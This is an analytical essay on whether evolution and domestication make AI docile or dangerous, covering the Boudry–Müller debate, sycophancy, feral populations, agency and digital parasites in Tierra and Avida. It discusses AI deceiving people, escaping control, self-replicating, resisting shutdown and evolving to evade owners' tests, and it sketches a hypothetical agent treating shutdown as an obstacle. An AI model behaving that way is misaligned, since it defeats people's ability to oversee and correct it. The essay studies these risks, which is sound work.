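A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Boudry and Friederich would call both domesticated, and they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

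An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would hide them only if it were already selfish, so the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain. Natural selection could produce deception only if the deception built up over many generations without developers responding effectively. This is a good reply to the claim that selection by people creates selfishness. It doesn't address selfishness that arises some other way, perhaps by accident in training, and goes unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich leave such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian.

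### Bred to please

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking where values come from. Living things that fail to keep themselves going die out. But an animal can't learn from a fatal mistake, so evolution has equipped animals with internal substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Heylighen calls these substitutes "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, and thinks an organism's values consist of many of them, built up in layers.

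Technologies spread when they are useful to people, and training lets AI developers select for usefulness without waiting for the market to eliminate bad products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they use people's judgments of a model's answers to strengthen some tendencies and weaken others. The resulting preferences reflect what users like, whereas an animal's reflect what kept its ancestors alive. Heylighen therefore thinks people have selected AI to be the opposite of selfish. He says that if the power failed in a data centre, the AI would stop without trying to get the power back.

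Heylighen warns of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot may confirm a user's paranoid beliefs, which may then grow more extreme. He cites reports of people who developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots had encouraged their thinking.

Boudry also mentions sycophancy as a sign of how thoroughly people have domesticated AI. It is such a sign, but it also involves a conflict over purpose. Developers want their systems to benefit people, but what they can measure is approval. They use it as a proxy for benefit, and it fails when users like something harmful. A program can therefore be bred very successfully and be entirely unselfish, yet still be bad for the person using it.

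### Many breeders with different aims

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls the comparison with domestic animals falsely reassuring. Boudry answered in an essay and then in a letter to the same journal, which published a reply from Müller and colleagues in July 2026. Both sides agree that breeding differs from blind selection and that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous. They disagree about how close such evolution is and whether breeding will remain under control in the meantime.

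Boudry quotes one of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objections, that his account assumes someone is in charge. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then copy and modify the model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. The three researchers think this looks more like ecology than farming.

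Boudry replies that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and the different kinds of dog without a central programme, often without thinking about it, and their different tastes made the animals more varied. He thinks this makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

He is probably right about convergence, but one dangerous lineage might be enough to cause a disaster, and such a lineage becomes more likely as the number of independent breeders grows. Breeding without thinking about it also gives people less control. Darwin called this "unconscious selection" and placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection, because nobody intends the result. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" to determine when such a system needs regulation, which would examine both the model and the whole system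 around it.

Some of the breeders may also want harmful things. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that after a company selects a model for docility, a platform can select versions that keep people's attention or slip past filters, and hostile users can select versions that are better at attacking. They think these later rounds can bring "selfish" traits back. Boudry answers that people are still choosing the traits for their own reasons, as tobacco companies did when they designed addictive cigarettes. He says that calling the software selfish is like saying that poodle genes manipulate people's fondness for fluff. Müller and his co-authors are more willing to say that what people breed can manipulate them, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC.

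Boudry seems right about the word, since a criminal's motives are enough to explain criminal software. But this makes the reassuring claim much narrower, because software that people breed then serves its breeder, whose interests may conflict with everyone else's. Some of the traits that a criminal wants, such as the ability to evade detection, would also help the software spread by itself if it escaped the criminal's control, and blind selection would not have to produce those traits from scratch.

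### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main objection is that people breed AI for intelligence rather than for something like milk. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding for intelligence will increase the "ability and probability" of AI systems to deceive people and escape control.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have been improving them for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster, yet they are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

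Chess is a narrow skill, however, and has little to do with escaping. The ability to plan, write code and persuade people is more relevant. The two sides also partly address different questions. Boudry doubts that intelligent software would want to escape, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people could stop software that did.

The Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, makes the dispute more precise. If every copy is exactly as docile as its parent, then in each generation

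change in average docility = Cov(relative fitness, docility)

The covariance on the right is positive when docile variants leave more copies than average. Suppose half of all AI systems accept shutdown, and these leave 10% more copies than average while the others leave 10% fewer. The covariance is 0.05, so the docile share rises from 50% to 55%. Customers who reject disobedient systems make the covariance larger. If customers also pay for intelligence, and the most intelligent variants tend to be less docile, the covariance shrinks and could become negative.

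We can't tell from domestic animals which effect would be stronger. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reports that domestication has shrunk the brains of many mammals, birds and fish. Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, but this finding gives little precedent for making animals both much tamer and much more intelligent.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI by what it does (its "phenotype") because they can't follow how it works inside. Behavioural tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails catastrophically once in every 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Over a million tasks, the system would fail catastrophically about 100 times.

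Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for millennia, choosing dogs by looks and behavior without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog doesn't know that the breeder is judging it. A dog breeder's mistake also affects one litter, while a company may run copies of the same faulty model in millions of places.

Another warning in the reply is that deception gives AI leverage over people. Boudry thinks current models produce only the appearance of deception, because they learned from human writing and will continue a story about a rogue AI as readily as a love story. He adds that companies retrain models that deceive, which makes deception a disadvantage. But companies can retrain only against deception they find. If their methods miss some, the deception that remains will be the kind that is harder to detect.

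### How near and how cautious

*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", after the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry objected that the virus's ancestors had been adapting to hosts in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI has been under domestication for its whole history.

Müller and colleagues agree about the virus but say that Boudry misread the comparison. They meant that people already knew how such diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that most virologists would accept this, since many had expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Either way, the comparison now supports regulation but is no longer evidence that the danger is close.

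Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or broke into other computers to do it. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution. The ability still bears directly on Boudry's position, because people control a domestic system's reproduction only while it can't reproduce without them.

Müller and colleagues think the precautionary principle requires people to act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Boudry objects that the principle covers the risks of adopting a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuels, and for several countries' decision to suspend a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, though the disease itself carried a greater risk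 of them. He also doubts that expertise in machine learning makes someone an authority on what machines would want. But he takes seriously the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle," which applies to risks that are truly grave and irreversible.

Both sides would take the most obvious precaution, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Even on Boudry's view, the ban would sacrifice little, because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. The disagreement matters more for the complete, centralised control over reproduction that Müller and colleagues want. Such control would be hard to combine with models that anyone can download, so it would mean giving up whatever benefits those models bring.

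### What feral animals and plants keep

A domesticated population goes feral when it reproduces without human control. Boudry and Friederich concede that this would be a grave danger with superintelligent AI. If AI systems competed for resources and reproduced over many generations, the survivors would probably seek dominance and resist being switched off. Such competition might start by accident, or someone might set it up on purpose. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection, but those systems wouldn't necessarily be any kinder to people.

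By 2026 Boudry thought that some AI would probably go feral eventually and would be very hard to eliminate. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he points out that smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated. But he expects an arms race without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which docile AI would help hunt down the feral kind. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, he says, and predators rarely eat all their prey.

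Most computer viruses don't vary and so, according to Boudry's own paper, can't really evolve, which makes their record less reassuring. Boudry also notes that humans are an exception to his rule about predators, since they were far more intelligent than their prey and drove several species of large animal to extinction.

A lot would depend on whether feral AI kept the docility that people had bred into it. A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that it would keep much of that docility, since feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. Gering and colleagues find that feral populations keep some bred traits and lose others, rather than simply turning back into their wild ancestors.

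Traits that depend on human protection tend to disappear without it. Cultivated rice holds on to its seeds until harvest, which suits farmers but seriously handicaps a plant that has to sow itself. Weedy rice, much of which descends from cultivated rice, has gone back to dropping its seeds, which can lie dormant in the soil until spring. Competition with the weed can cause losses of up to half the crop, according to *Red pericarp trait, common to weedy rice, contributes to freezing tolerance*. In the United States, two groups of weedy rice regained the ability to drop their seeds through changes in different parts of the genome, and neither group simply reversed the main mutation that farmers had favoured.

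Tameness also seems fragile. Gering and colleagues report that feral roosters, quail and guppies were more fearful, more aggressive and more alert to predators than domestic ones. According to *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial*, feral animals tend to lose friendly social behaviour and usually become aggressive again in response to threats.

Bred traits are more likely to last outside the farm if they are useful or harmless there. Feral pigs on Pacific islands often keep their domestic coat colours. Genes that made farm pigs more fertile may also have raised fertility in wild populations that interbred with them. Gering and colleagues suspect that genes for fast growth and high fertility are often an advantage in nature.

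Most feral mammals haven't regained the brain size of their wild ancestors. *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation* found no recovery in feral pigs in Australia after 200 years. But *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) found a recovery in mink, and dingoes have larger brains than domestic dogs of similar size. Feral rabbits have unusually varied skulls, and *From wild to domestic and in between* suggests that some of the shapes may be new adaptations to places where their ancestors never lived.

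Feral populations often live close to people, so they adapt to human surroundings. Some weedy rice in Southeast Asia has interbred with wild rice, and *Porous borders at the wild-crop interface promote weed adaptation in Southeast Asia* explains that selection should then favour wild traits that are useful in a farmer's field, such as dropping seeds, and discard others, such as sprawling along the ground.

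Gering and colleagues warn that the evidence on feral animals has gaps, because many researchers compared them with domestic animals that weren't their ancestors, and few separated inherited changes from learned ones. Feral rice and chickens also had wild ancestors, and sometimes wild relatives to interbreed with. AI has neither, so it would have to evolve the traits of a wild replicator for the first time or copy them from other software.

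If the pattern does carry over, feral software would lose its docility in stages. Eagerness to please might last a long time, because people could delete the software and would have less reason to delete programs they liked. Acceptance of shutdown would probably disappear first, because any program that accepted it would stop making copies of itself.

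## The case that evolved programs have no goals of their own

Writers on both sides of the debate say that software wants to survive, tries to spread or resists control. Such words may be only figurative when applied to simple evolved programs. A program that "accepts" shutdown, for example, may just lack an instruction to prevent it. If the words are only figurative, Ray's confined organisms have evolutionary interests but no goals, and a conflict with them would be very different from a conflict with something that had plans.

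### When an organism counts as an agent

Biologists often say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, although a cactus can't plan. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking". It means describing other living things in terms of goals, interests and strategies, concepts that people first applied to rational human beings.

Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* explains that Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists use the idea of an agent. They can treat an evolved organism as an agent, which Okasha thinks is often justified, or they can treat natural selection itself as one, which he thinks often leads to confusion. Selection has no aim, and Okasha finds no theoretical reason to believe that it generally maximises fitness.

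Even an organism can be said to have goals only if it has what Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls "unity of purpose". Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall end, its own fitness. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. It forages like any other ant by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get inside a sheep. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant did was for its own benefit would misunderstand its behavior.

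Digital organisms meet this condition unusually well. When a program copies itself whole, each of its instructions is copied the same number of times, so none can gain at the expense of the others. Ray's wording is harder to defend, because he wrote that each evolving *species* does whatever it can to survive. Okasha thinks a group counts as an agent only in special cases where it resembles a single organism, and a species of competing programs does not resemble one.

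But meeting the condition only makes talk of goals useful. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha thinks the bee doesn't really want anything and is simply responding to its hormones. The "goal" the biologist describes is the evolutionary function of the behaviour. His *Concepts of Agency in Biology* (2023) treats this as-if agency as a useful device that leaves open whether the organism really has the attributes of an agent.

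Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees and that agential language is too easy to apply. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of the cell that supply energy) make the plant's male organs sterile, which helps those genes spread without benefiting the plant. Okasha takes this as a case where the plant stops looking like an agent. Wilson points out that one could equally say the plant "tolerates" its mitochondria. If agential language can fit any outcome this easily, the fact that it fits a digital organism is weak evidence that the organism has goals.

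### A program that models nothing

Natural selection can act on a very simple program, provided that the machine makes occasional copying errors and memory is limited. For example:

1. Find the addresses where this program begins and ends.
2. Ask the machine for a free block of memory of the same length.
3. Copy the next instruction into the block.
4. If any instructions remain, go back to step 3.
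5. Start the copy running as a separate program, then go back to step 2.

This program counts the instructions it has copied and stops when the count matches its length. It keeps track of its own steps and not of the state of the copy, which suggests that it doesn't have the goal of making a complete copy. If a neighbouring program overwrites the first half of the new copy while the second half is still in progress, the program won't repair the damage. It will reach the end of its count and start the broken copy running.

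A longer program might check each copy against the original and correct any errors. That program would have a goal in the thin sense, since it would represent a matching copy and adjust its behaviour to produce one. But it wouldn't represent its own survival, its rivals or the size of its lineage.

Okasha thinks an inner representation of this kind, which helps cause the behaviour, is the most promising basis for saying that a process really has a goal. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and nobody thinks the marble is aiming for it.

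In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue that organisms are executors of adaptations, meaning that they do what raised their ancestors' fitness, which keeps working only as long as present conditions resemble past ones. Selection built an organism's mechanisms in the past, and those mechanisms produce its behaviour now. Some of them pursue goals, such as keeping warm, but none needs to represent fitness. Tooby and Cosmides think people confuse the evolutionary process with the organisms it produces because feedback in evolution looks a little like goal-seeking, as variants that do well become more common. People then assume that the supposed goal of the process, leaving more descendants, must also be the goal of the organisms.

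Suppose experimenters using Avida stop rewarding organisms with extra processor time for computing NAND. An organism that computes NAND will keep doing so, even though the work now only slows its copying. Mutants that have lost the NAND code copy themselves faster and will gradually take over, so the population adjusts to the change without any individual organism adjusting to it.

Okasha describes a similar test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses on rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes it dislike the food. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour is a habit. If it stops, that is evidence that it was pressing to get something it wanted. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn that a different action now produces the reward. He argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha considers the second too strict, but the NAND organism fails the first.

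### Is useful prediction enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject the search for hidden representations. He recommends the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess program does this when they ask what a strong player would do next, since reading the code would take far too long. On Dennett's view, as Okasha reports it, no sharp line separates real goals from as-if ones, and all that matters is whether the stance helps predict the system's behaviour.

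Talking about goals is often useful. Gardner (2019), responding to Okasha, points out that people can easily solve logical problems framed in terms of agents with goals, even when the same problems stump them in other forms. He thinks biologists who can reason this way will notice patterns they would miss if they could only calculate gene frequencies. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, defends talk of AI motivations on similar grounds. In a reply to a critic, quoted by Boudry, it says engineers at AI companies talk this way because it is "useful and predictive".

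Godfrey-Smith accused biologists who think this way of "Darwinian paranoia". According to *Agential thinking*, Dennett complained that Godfrey-Smith gave neither illuminating examples nor an extended argument. Okasha gives a good example of the danger, though. *Portia* spiders look as if they are planning when they hunt. They seem to study the ground before setting out, then take long detours to reach their prey, often losing sight of it on the way. Experimenters found that the spiders follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which usually leads them along the right route. Someone who credited the spider with a plan would misunderstand how it hunts, and would probably expect it to cope with arrangements of lines that make the rule fail.

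Dennett's own standard therefore largely supports the sceptics. If we assume that the five-step program wants to copy itself, we will expect it to repair a damaged copy. If we assume that the Avida organism wants processor time, we will expect it to drop NAND when the reward for it stops. Both predictions fail, while a plain description of the code gives the correct prediction in both cases. The intentional stance works better for the whole population, since "they will find a way to copy faster" is a reasonable forecast over many generations. But that forecast treats selection as the agent, which is the kind of agential thinking Okasha warned against.

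### Boudry's replication test

In 2026 Boudry proposed that having an interest requires a feedback loop of differential replication, in which what something does affects how many copies of it there will be. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, and neither do its genes. He thinks the genes have interests all the same, because how common they become depends on whether the deception works.

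By this test, the five-step program and the organisms in Tierra have interests. A language model in use has none because, according to Boudry, its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives people. These interests are evolutionary, so a program of a few dozen instructions can have them, as a bacterium does, even though a system able to discuss philosophy lacks them.

The criterion works less well when Boudry applies it to goals. He distinguishes the narrow, programmed targets of digital systems from the goals of evolved creatures, which he describes as fixed drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation. Tierra's organisms fit neither description. They have the replication loop, but nothing in the five-step program resembles a sense of self. So the loop isn't enough to produce drives, and Boudry expects that drives would take millions of rounds of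 selection to evolve.

The loop isn't necessary for having goals either. A mule is almost always sterile, so its behaviour doesn't affect how many mules there will be, but it plainly wants its hay. Boudry could answer that horses and donkeys acquired their appetites through replication and passed them on to mules. That seems right, but it changes the criterion from what a system stands to gain to how it came to be the way it is. A language model has nothing to gain once people are using it, but under the new criterion that doesn't settle whether its training gave it goals.

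A system can have a goal without any history of replication. Engineers might write a program to keep a warehouse stocked, which models suppliers, plans months ahead and finds another route when a strike closes a port. Even if nobody has ever copied this program, it has a goal by any reasonable standard, and it adjusts to changes that would defeat the five-step program. If the owner decides to close the warehouse but the program keeps ordering stock, its goal conflicts with what the owner wants. It might even treat being switched off as an obstacle to deliveries.

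Boudry would call its target narrow and point out that current systems sit idle until someone asks them for something. But a system can have a narrow target and wait for a request, yet really pursue that target once it starts. A reader of his essay made the related objection that AI agents already pursue goals over short periods, and that these periods are quickly getting longer.

He has a better argument, which he takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. A single AI service may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, perform a brief task and stop, so there may be no lasting entity for the goals to belong to. This is Okasha's point about unity of purpose, applied to machines. But the argument depends on how engineers build AI, and they can also build a single agent that keeps its records and plans from one month to the next.

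### What a confined organism's behaviour can be about

Tooby and Cosmides argue that the structure of an adaptation reflects the recurring features of the environments in which it evolved. For organisms in a sealed virtual machine, those features are free memory, processor time, copying errors and other programs. People aren't among them, so nothing these organisms do is about people. The owner can watch the machine or pause it for a week, and the organisms' instructions will still run exactly as they would have otherwise. Even switching the machine off for good can't shape their behaviour, because it ends every variant alike.

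This changes once people's actions affect which variants leave copies, and even a very small effect can be enough. Suppose the owner looks through the population every generation and deletes one program in 100 because its output looks odd. A variant whose output never looks odd leaves 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as many copies as the rest. Starting at one in 1,000, it reaches half the population in about 687 generations, which is less than half the length of one of Ray's overnight runs. If the owner deleted the same number of programs at random, no variant would gain an advantage.

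The owner has now helped to shape the organisms' behaviour, but the organisms still needn't represent the owner. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that move up and down each day. They respond mainly to light, but the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them to avoid predators. A program could similarly evolve to behave differently whenever it received a number that appeared only in the owner's tests. The response's function would be to stop a person from deleting the program, but the program would detect only the number. If the owner changed the number, the response would fail.

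Representing people would be much harder for a digital organism. A model of its owner would require extra instructions, which slow down copying, so selection would favor the model only if it predicted something useful that a simpler cue would miss. An organism that receives only a few numbers from outside has almost nothing to build such a model from.

Language models are nearly the opposite case. They learn from text full of information about people, so their behaviour can be about people from the start, but by Boudry's test they have no interests of their own. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about software that would combine the two, competing to leave copies when it already had detailed information about people.

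### Whether anything is good for a program

An organism without goals might still have a welfare. Acid rain seems to be bad for a maple tree, although the tree neither feels it nor wants it to stop. Basl and Sandler (2013), in *The good of non-sentient entities*, explain this through natural selection. On their account, the tree's parts exist because of what they did for its ancestors. This gives the tree ends of its own, and whatever helps or hinders those ends is good or bad for it. They find no reason to deny that synthetic organisms have a good of their own in the same way. If the argument also covers digital organisms, a shortage of memory is bad for the five-step program.

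Basl and Sandler accept that this conclusion implies ordinary artefacts have a good of their own too, because people choose the parts of an artefact for what they do. On this view, rust is bad for a car in the same sense that acid rain is bad for a maple. Having a good is then so common that it can hardly settle how people should treat something. Basl later argued in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* that those who give moral status to every living thing must either give up the idea that insentient organisms have a welfare or extend moral status to many things that nobody wants to include.

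Veit argues in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that nothing can have a welfare without consciousness, even if it has preferences or knowledge, so neutering Ray's data-processing programs harms nobody unless they are conscious. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey note in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* that people restrict what researchers may do to mice but show no concern for the bacteria in their experiments. They want philosophers to work out where digital organisms belong before anyone creates ones that might suffer. The five-step program shows no sign of being more like a mouse than a bacterium.

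### Which conflicts need a goal

Conflicts over resources and over purpose can arise without goals, as computer worms and badly chosen fitness functions show. An evolutionary interest tends to make a conflict over resources worse, because variants that take more of what people want may leave more copies. The warehouse program shows that a conflict over purpose can also come from a goal in a program that has no evolutionary interest.

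Goals matter most in a conflict over control. Selection alone is likely to produce resistance to methods people have already used to stop the programs, and a new method will fail only against programs that happen to have some protection from it. A system with the goal of staying in operation that could also model the people trying to stop it might work out how to defeat a method that neither it nor its ancestors had encountered.

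## What digital organisms evolved to do to one another

A program doesn't need goals to exploit its neighbours. The organism that Ray wrote for Tierra could only copy itself, yet its descendants soon began to run one another's code, and some couldn't reproduce without doing so. Tierra and the experiments that followed it are the best evidence on whether selfish behaviour appears without anyone designing it. They also give some idea of when evolved programs help one another instead.

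### How Tierra works

Tierra's organisms share one block of memory, which Ray (1992) called the soup. In most of his runs, it held about 60,000 instructions. Each organism has its own simulated processor, and the system runs these processors in turn, a few instructions at a time. If all turns are the same length, short programs have an advantage because they finish copying themselves sooner. Ray could cancel this advantage by making each organism's turns proportional to the length of its program.

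When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins to remove organisms. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removes the organism at the top. An organism can move up a place when one of its instructions causes an error, so faulty programs tend to die young, but sound programs usually reach the top eventually too. The system also flips bits at random, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that organisms copy, and fewer in the soup at large.

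An organism can write only to memory the system has assigned to it, but it can read and run any other organism's code. This mattered a great deal because of how Tierra's programs locate the code they run next.

In most machine languages, a jump instruction gives the exact address of the code to run next. Ray replaced addresses with patterns, an idea he took from molecules that bind when their surfaces fit together. His language has two instructions that do nothing, NOP_0 and NOP_1 (0 and 1 for short), and programs use short rows of them as labels. If the row 0001 follows a jump instruction, the system searches in both directions for the nearest complementary row, 1110, even beyond the organism's own code. The program then continues from there.

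### One wrong bit makes a parasite

Ray wrote a program he called the ancestor. It has 80 instructions, with the label 1111 at its beginning, 1110 at its end, and 1100 at the start of its copying routine. To reproduce, it finds its two ends, subtracts their addresses to get its length, requests a block of memory of that length, and calls the copying routine. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms have filled the soup to the reaper's threshold.

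Now suppose that a mutation flips one bit in the third place of the copying label, so that 1100 becomes 1110. The organism then has an "end" label in its middle. It measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it can if a complete organism is nearby:

1. The short program finds its own beginning and end and works out its length, 45.
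2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls the copying routine. Its own code contains no matching label, so the search continues into the neighbours' code, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and finds a routine there.
4. The short program's processor runs the neighbour's routine. That routine copies whatever the processor's registers (its small internal stores for numbers) point to. They still hold the short program's address and length, so the routine copies the short program.
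5. The routine then sends the processor back to the short program's code, which starts the copy running as a separate organism.

This is Tierra's first parasite, and it arises easily. At Ray's error rates, copying flips that bit about once every 5,000 to 12,500 copies. A full soup makes that many copies in about 13 to 33 generations, and other mutations can also produce parasites. Ray typically saw parasites within the first few million steps of a run, or roughly the first ten or twenty generations.

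The parasite takes nothing directly from its host. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), Ray compares it to someone reading a newspaper over another person's shoulder. It harms hosts by competing with them, since a shorter program copies itself sooner and fills space that hosts could have used. But a parasite that crowds out its hosts can no longer reproduce. When Ray ran hosts and parasites together without mutation, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, much like those of predators and prey.

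### Resistance, hyperparasites and cheats

Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted parasites. Ray tested one type by placing a 45-instruction parasite between two of them. The parasite copied itself for a while and then died out, whereas it could coexist with the ancestor indefinitely. Organisms with 79 instructions dominated some populations for long periods, while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Occasionally a parasite with 51 instructions managed to invade. One such parasite descended directly from the 45-instruction type and had seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one original instruction. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction variants against the same resistant host, and none could invade.

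Other hosts evolved to exploit parasites. One of these had 80 instructions, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. A parasite can use this host's copying routine once. The routine then sends the parasite's processor to the code that measures the host, instead of back to the parasite. That code replaces the parasite's address and length in the processor's registers with the host's, so the processor copies the host from then on.

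Ray called such hosts hyperparasites. He compared them to a neighbour who reroutes your electricity to the house next door while you go on paying for it. The first parasites only borrowed information, but hyperparasites take processor time, which every organism needs to reproduce. Ray also wrote that they deceive the parasite. This is figurative, because the code only overwrites two numbers, and nothing in it represents the parasite.

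Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of very similar organisms. A type with 61 instructions then spread, although it couldn't reproduce alone because neighbours had to complete one another's jumps. At one point, an organism's code jumped to a label at the end of a similar organism just before it in memory, and the processor then ran on into the start of the organism that had jumped. Ray thought the advantage of this type was its small size. It was 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because it could manage with shorter labels.

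Cheats eventually invaded these groups. One had only 27 instructions and sat between two cooperators, where it caught the processor passing from one to the other. It then substituted its own address and length, so the cooperators' processors copied the cheat. Evolution from the ancestor to the cheats took about a billion steps.

Ray didn't reward any behaviour, and he had originally written the ancestor only to help him debug the system. But he did decide what organisms could do to one another. Taylor points out that Tierra's language lets a program search a neighbour's code and then read or run it, so parasitism and related interactions could evolve while many other conceivable ones couldn't. Ray's settings also affected what evolved. Small parasites flourished when the length of turns favoured short programs. In long runs where size gave no advantage, programs abruptly grew from about 80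 instructions to between 400 and 800.

Selfish behaviour evolved without anyone asking for it, but only in forms that the machine made possible. In Tierra, exploitation was also easy, since a one-bit change to the ancestor produced the first parasite, which lacked nearly half of the ancestor's code.

### Parasites that researchers built in

A parasite like Ray's can't arise in Avida's usual setup because each organism runs in its own protected memory, so its neighbours can't read or run its code. Researchers who want parasites have to add them as a separate kind of organism. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living organisms and pathogens in Avida can't evolve into each other. Avida also rewards organisms for logic tasks, whereas Tierra's organisms compete mainly to copy themselves quickly.

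Experiments in Avida therefore can't show whether parasitism arises on its own, but they are a good way to measure its effects on hosts. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) required hosts to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resource they needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect a host if both performed the same function. It then took 80% of the host's processor time, so the host copied itself at a fifth of its normal speed.

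All the organisms began with NOT, one of the two simplest functions, which turns each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. The hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. Even the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that fit together exactly. Hosts were rewarded no more for EQU than for NOT, so without parasites, selection did not favor evolving it.

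Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations of hosts with parasites and 50 without. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex ones than hosts that never had any.

Parasites had this effect because they kept the ability to infect earlier kinds of host. A host can escape infection by switching to a function that the local parasites lack, so hosts could otherwise, in principle, have alternated between two easy functions forever. Many parasites could perform four or five functions, whereas most hosts performed only one. Because parasites already covered the easy functions, a host could usually escape only by evolving a harder one.

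Zaman and colleagues checked this explanation by repeating the contest with one host and one parasite in each round, so that a varied population of parasites couldn't build up. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites. They also replayed parasites from an earlier run, which changed over time but couldn't respond to the hosts they now faced. This produced some extra complexity, but much less than parasites evolving in response did.

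The hosts also evolved to adapt more readily. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them. The hosts could not foresee attacks, but lineages that could switch functions quickly were more likely to survive the next one. If people repeatedly tried to delete a population of programs, it might become more adaptable in the same way, and new methods of deletion would then be less reliable than against a population that had never been attacked.

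The researchers chose the rules of infection, including the 80% penalty, and different rules might have produced less complexity. Complexity can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida experiment that had none, researchers rewarded organisms more for harder functions, and EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the designers of Avida started each run with a human-written program that could copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes. Their main system contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with only ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. The computer picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the joined program for a limited number of steps, and cuts it back in half. The code can write anywhere in the joined pair, so each program can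 alter itself and its partner. There is no fitness function, and the number of programs never changes.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, a self-copying program took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected these takeovers partly by compressing the soup, because many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

These replicators reproduce by overwriting the partner they meet. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the process as if it were a chemical reaction,

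S + F → 2S

where S is the replicator and F is its "food", meaning any other program. Every birth therefore destroys somebody else's code. This is about as simple as exploitation can get, and it requires neither a written ancestor nor a reward. It doesn't even require random mutation, since about half of the runs without any mutation also ended in a takeover.

When the researchers put one handwritten replicator into a random soup, it took over in only 22% of short runs. When it is paired with another program, its code comes second half the time, and the other program may destroy it before it runs.

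Competition continued after the first takeover. In one version, the programs ran on a simulated Z80, a real processor design, and could interact only with their neighbours on a grid. Several kinds of replicator spread and coexisted, some in what the researchers call a sort of symbiosis. Replicators that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory later replaced these earlier kinds.

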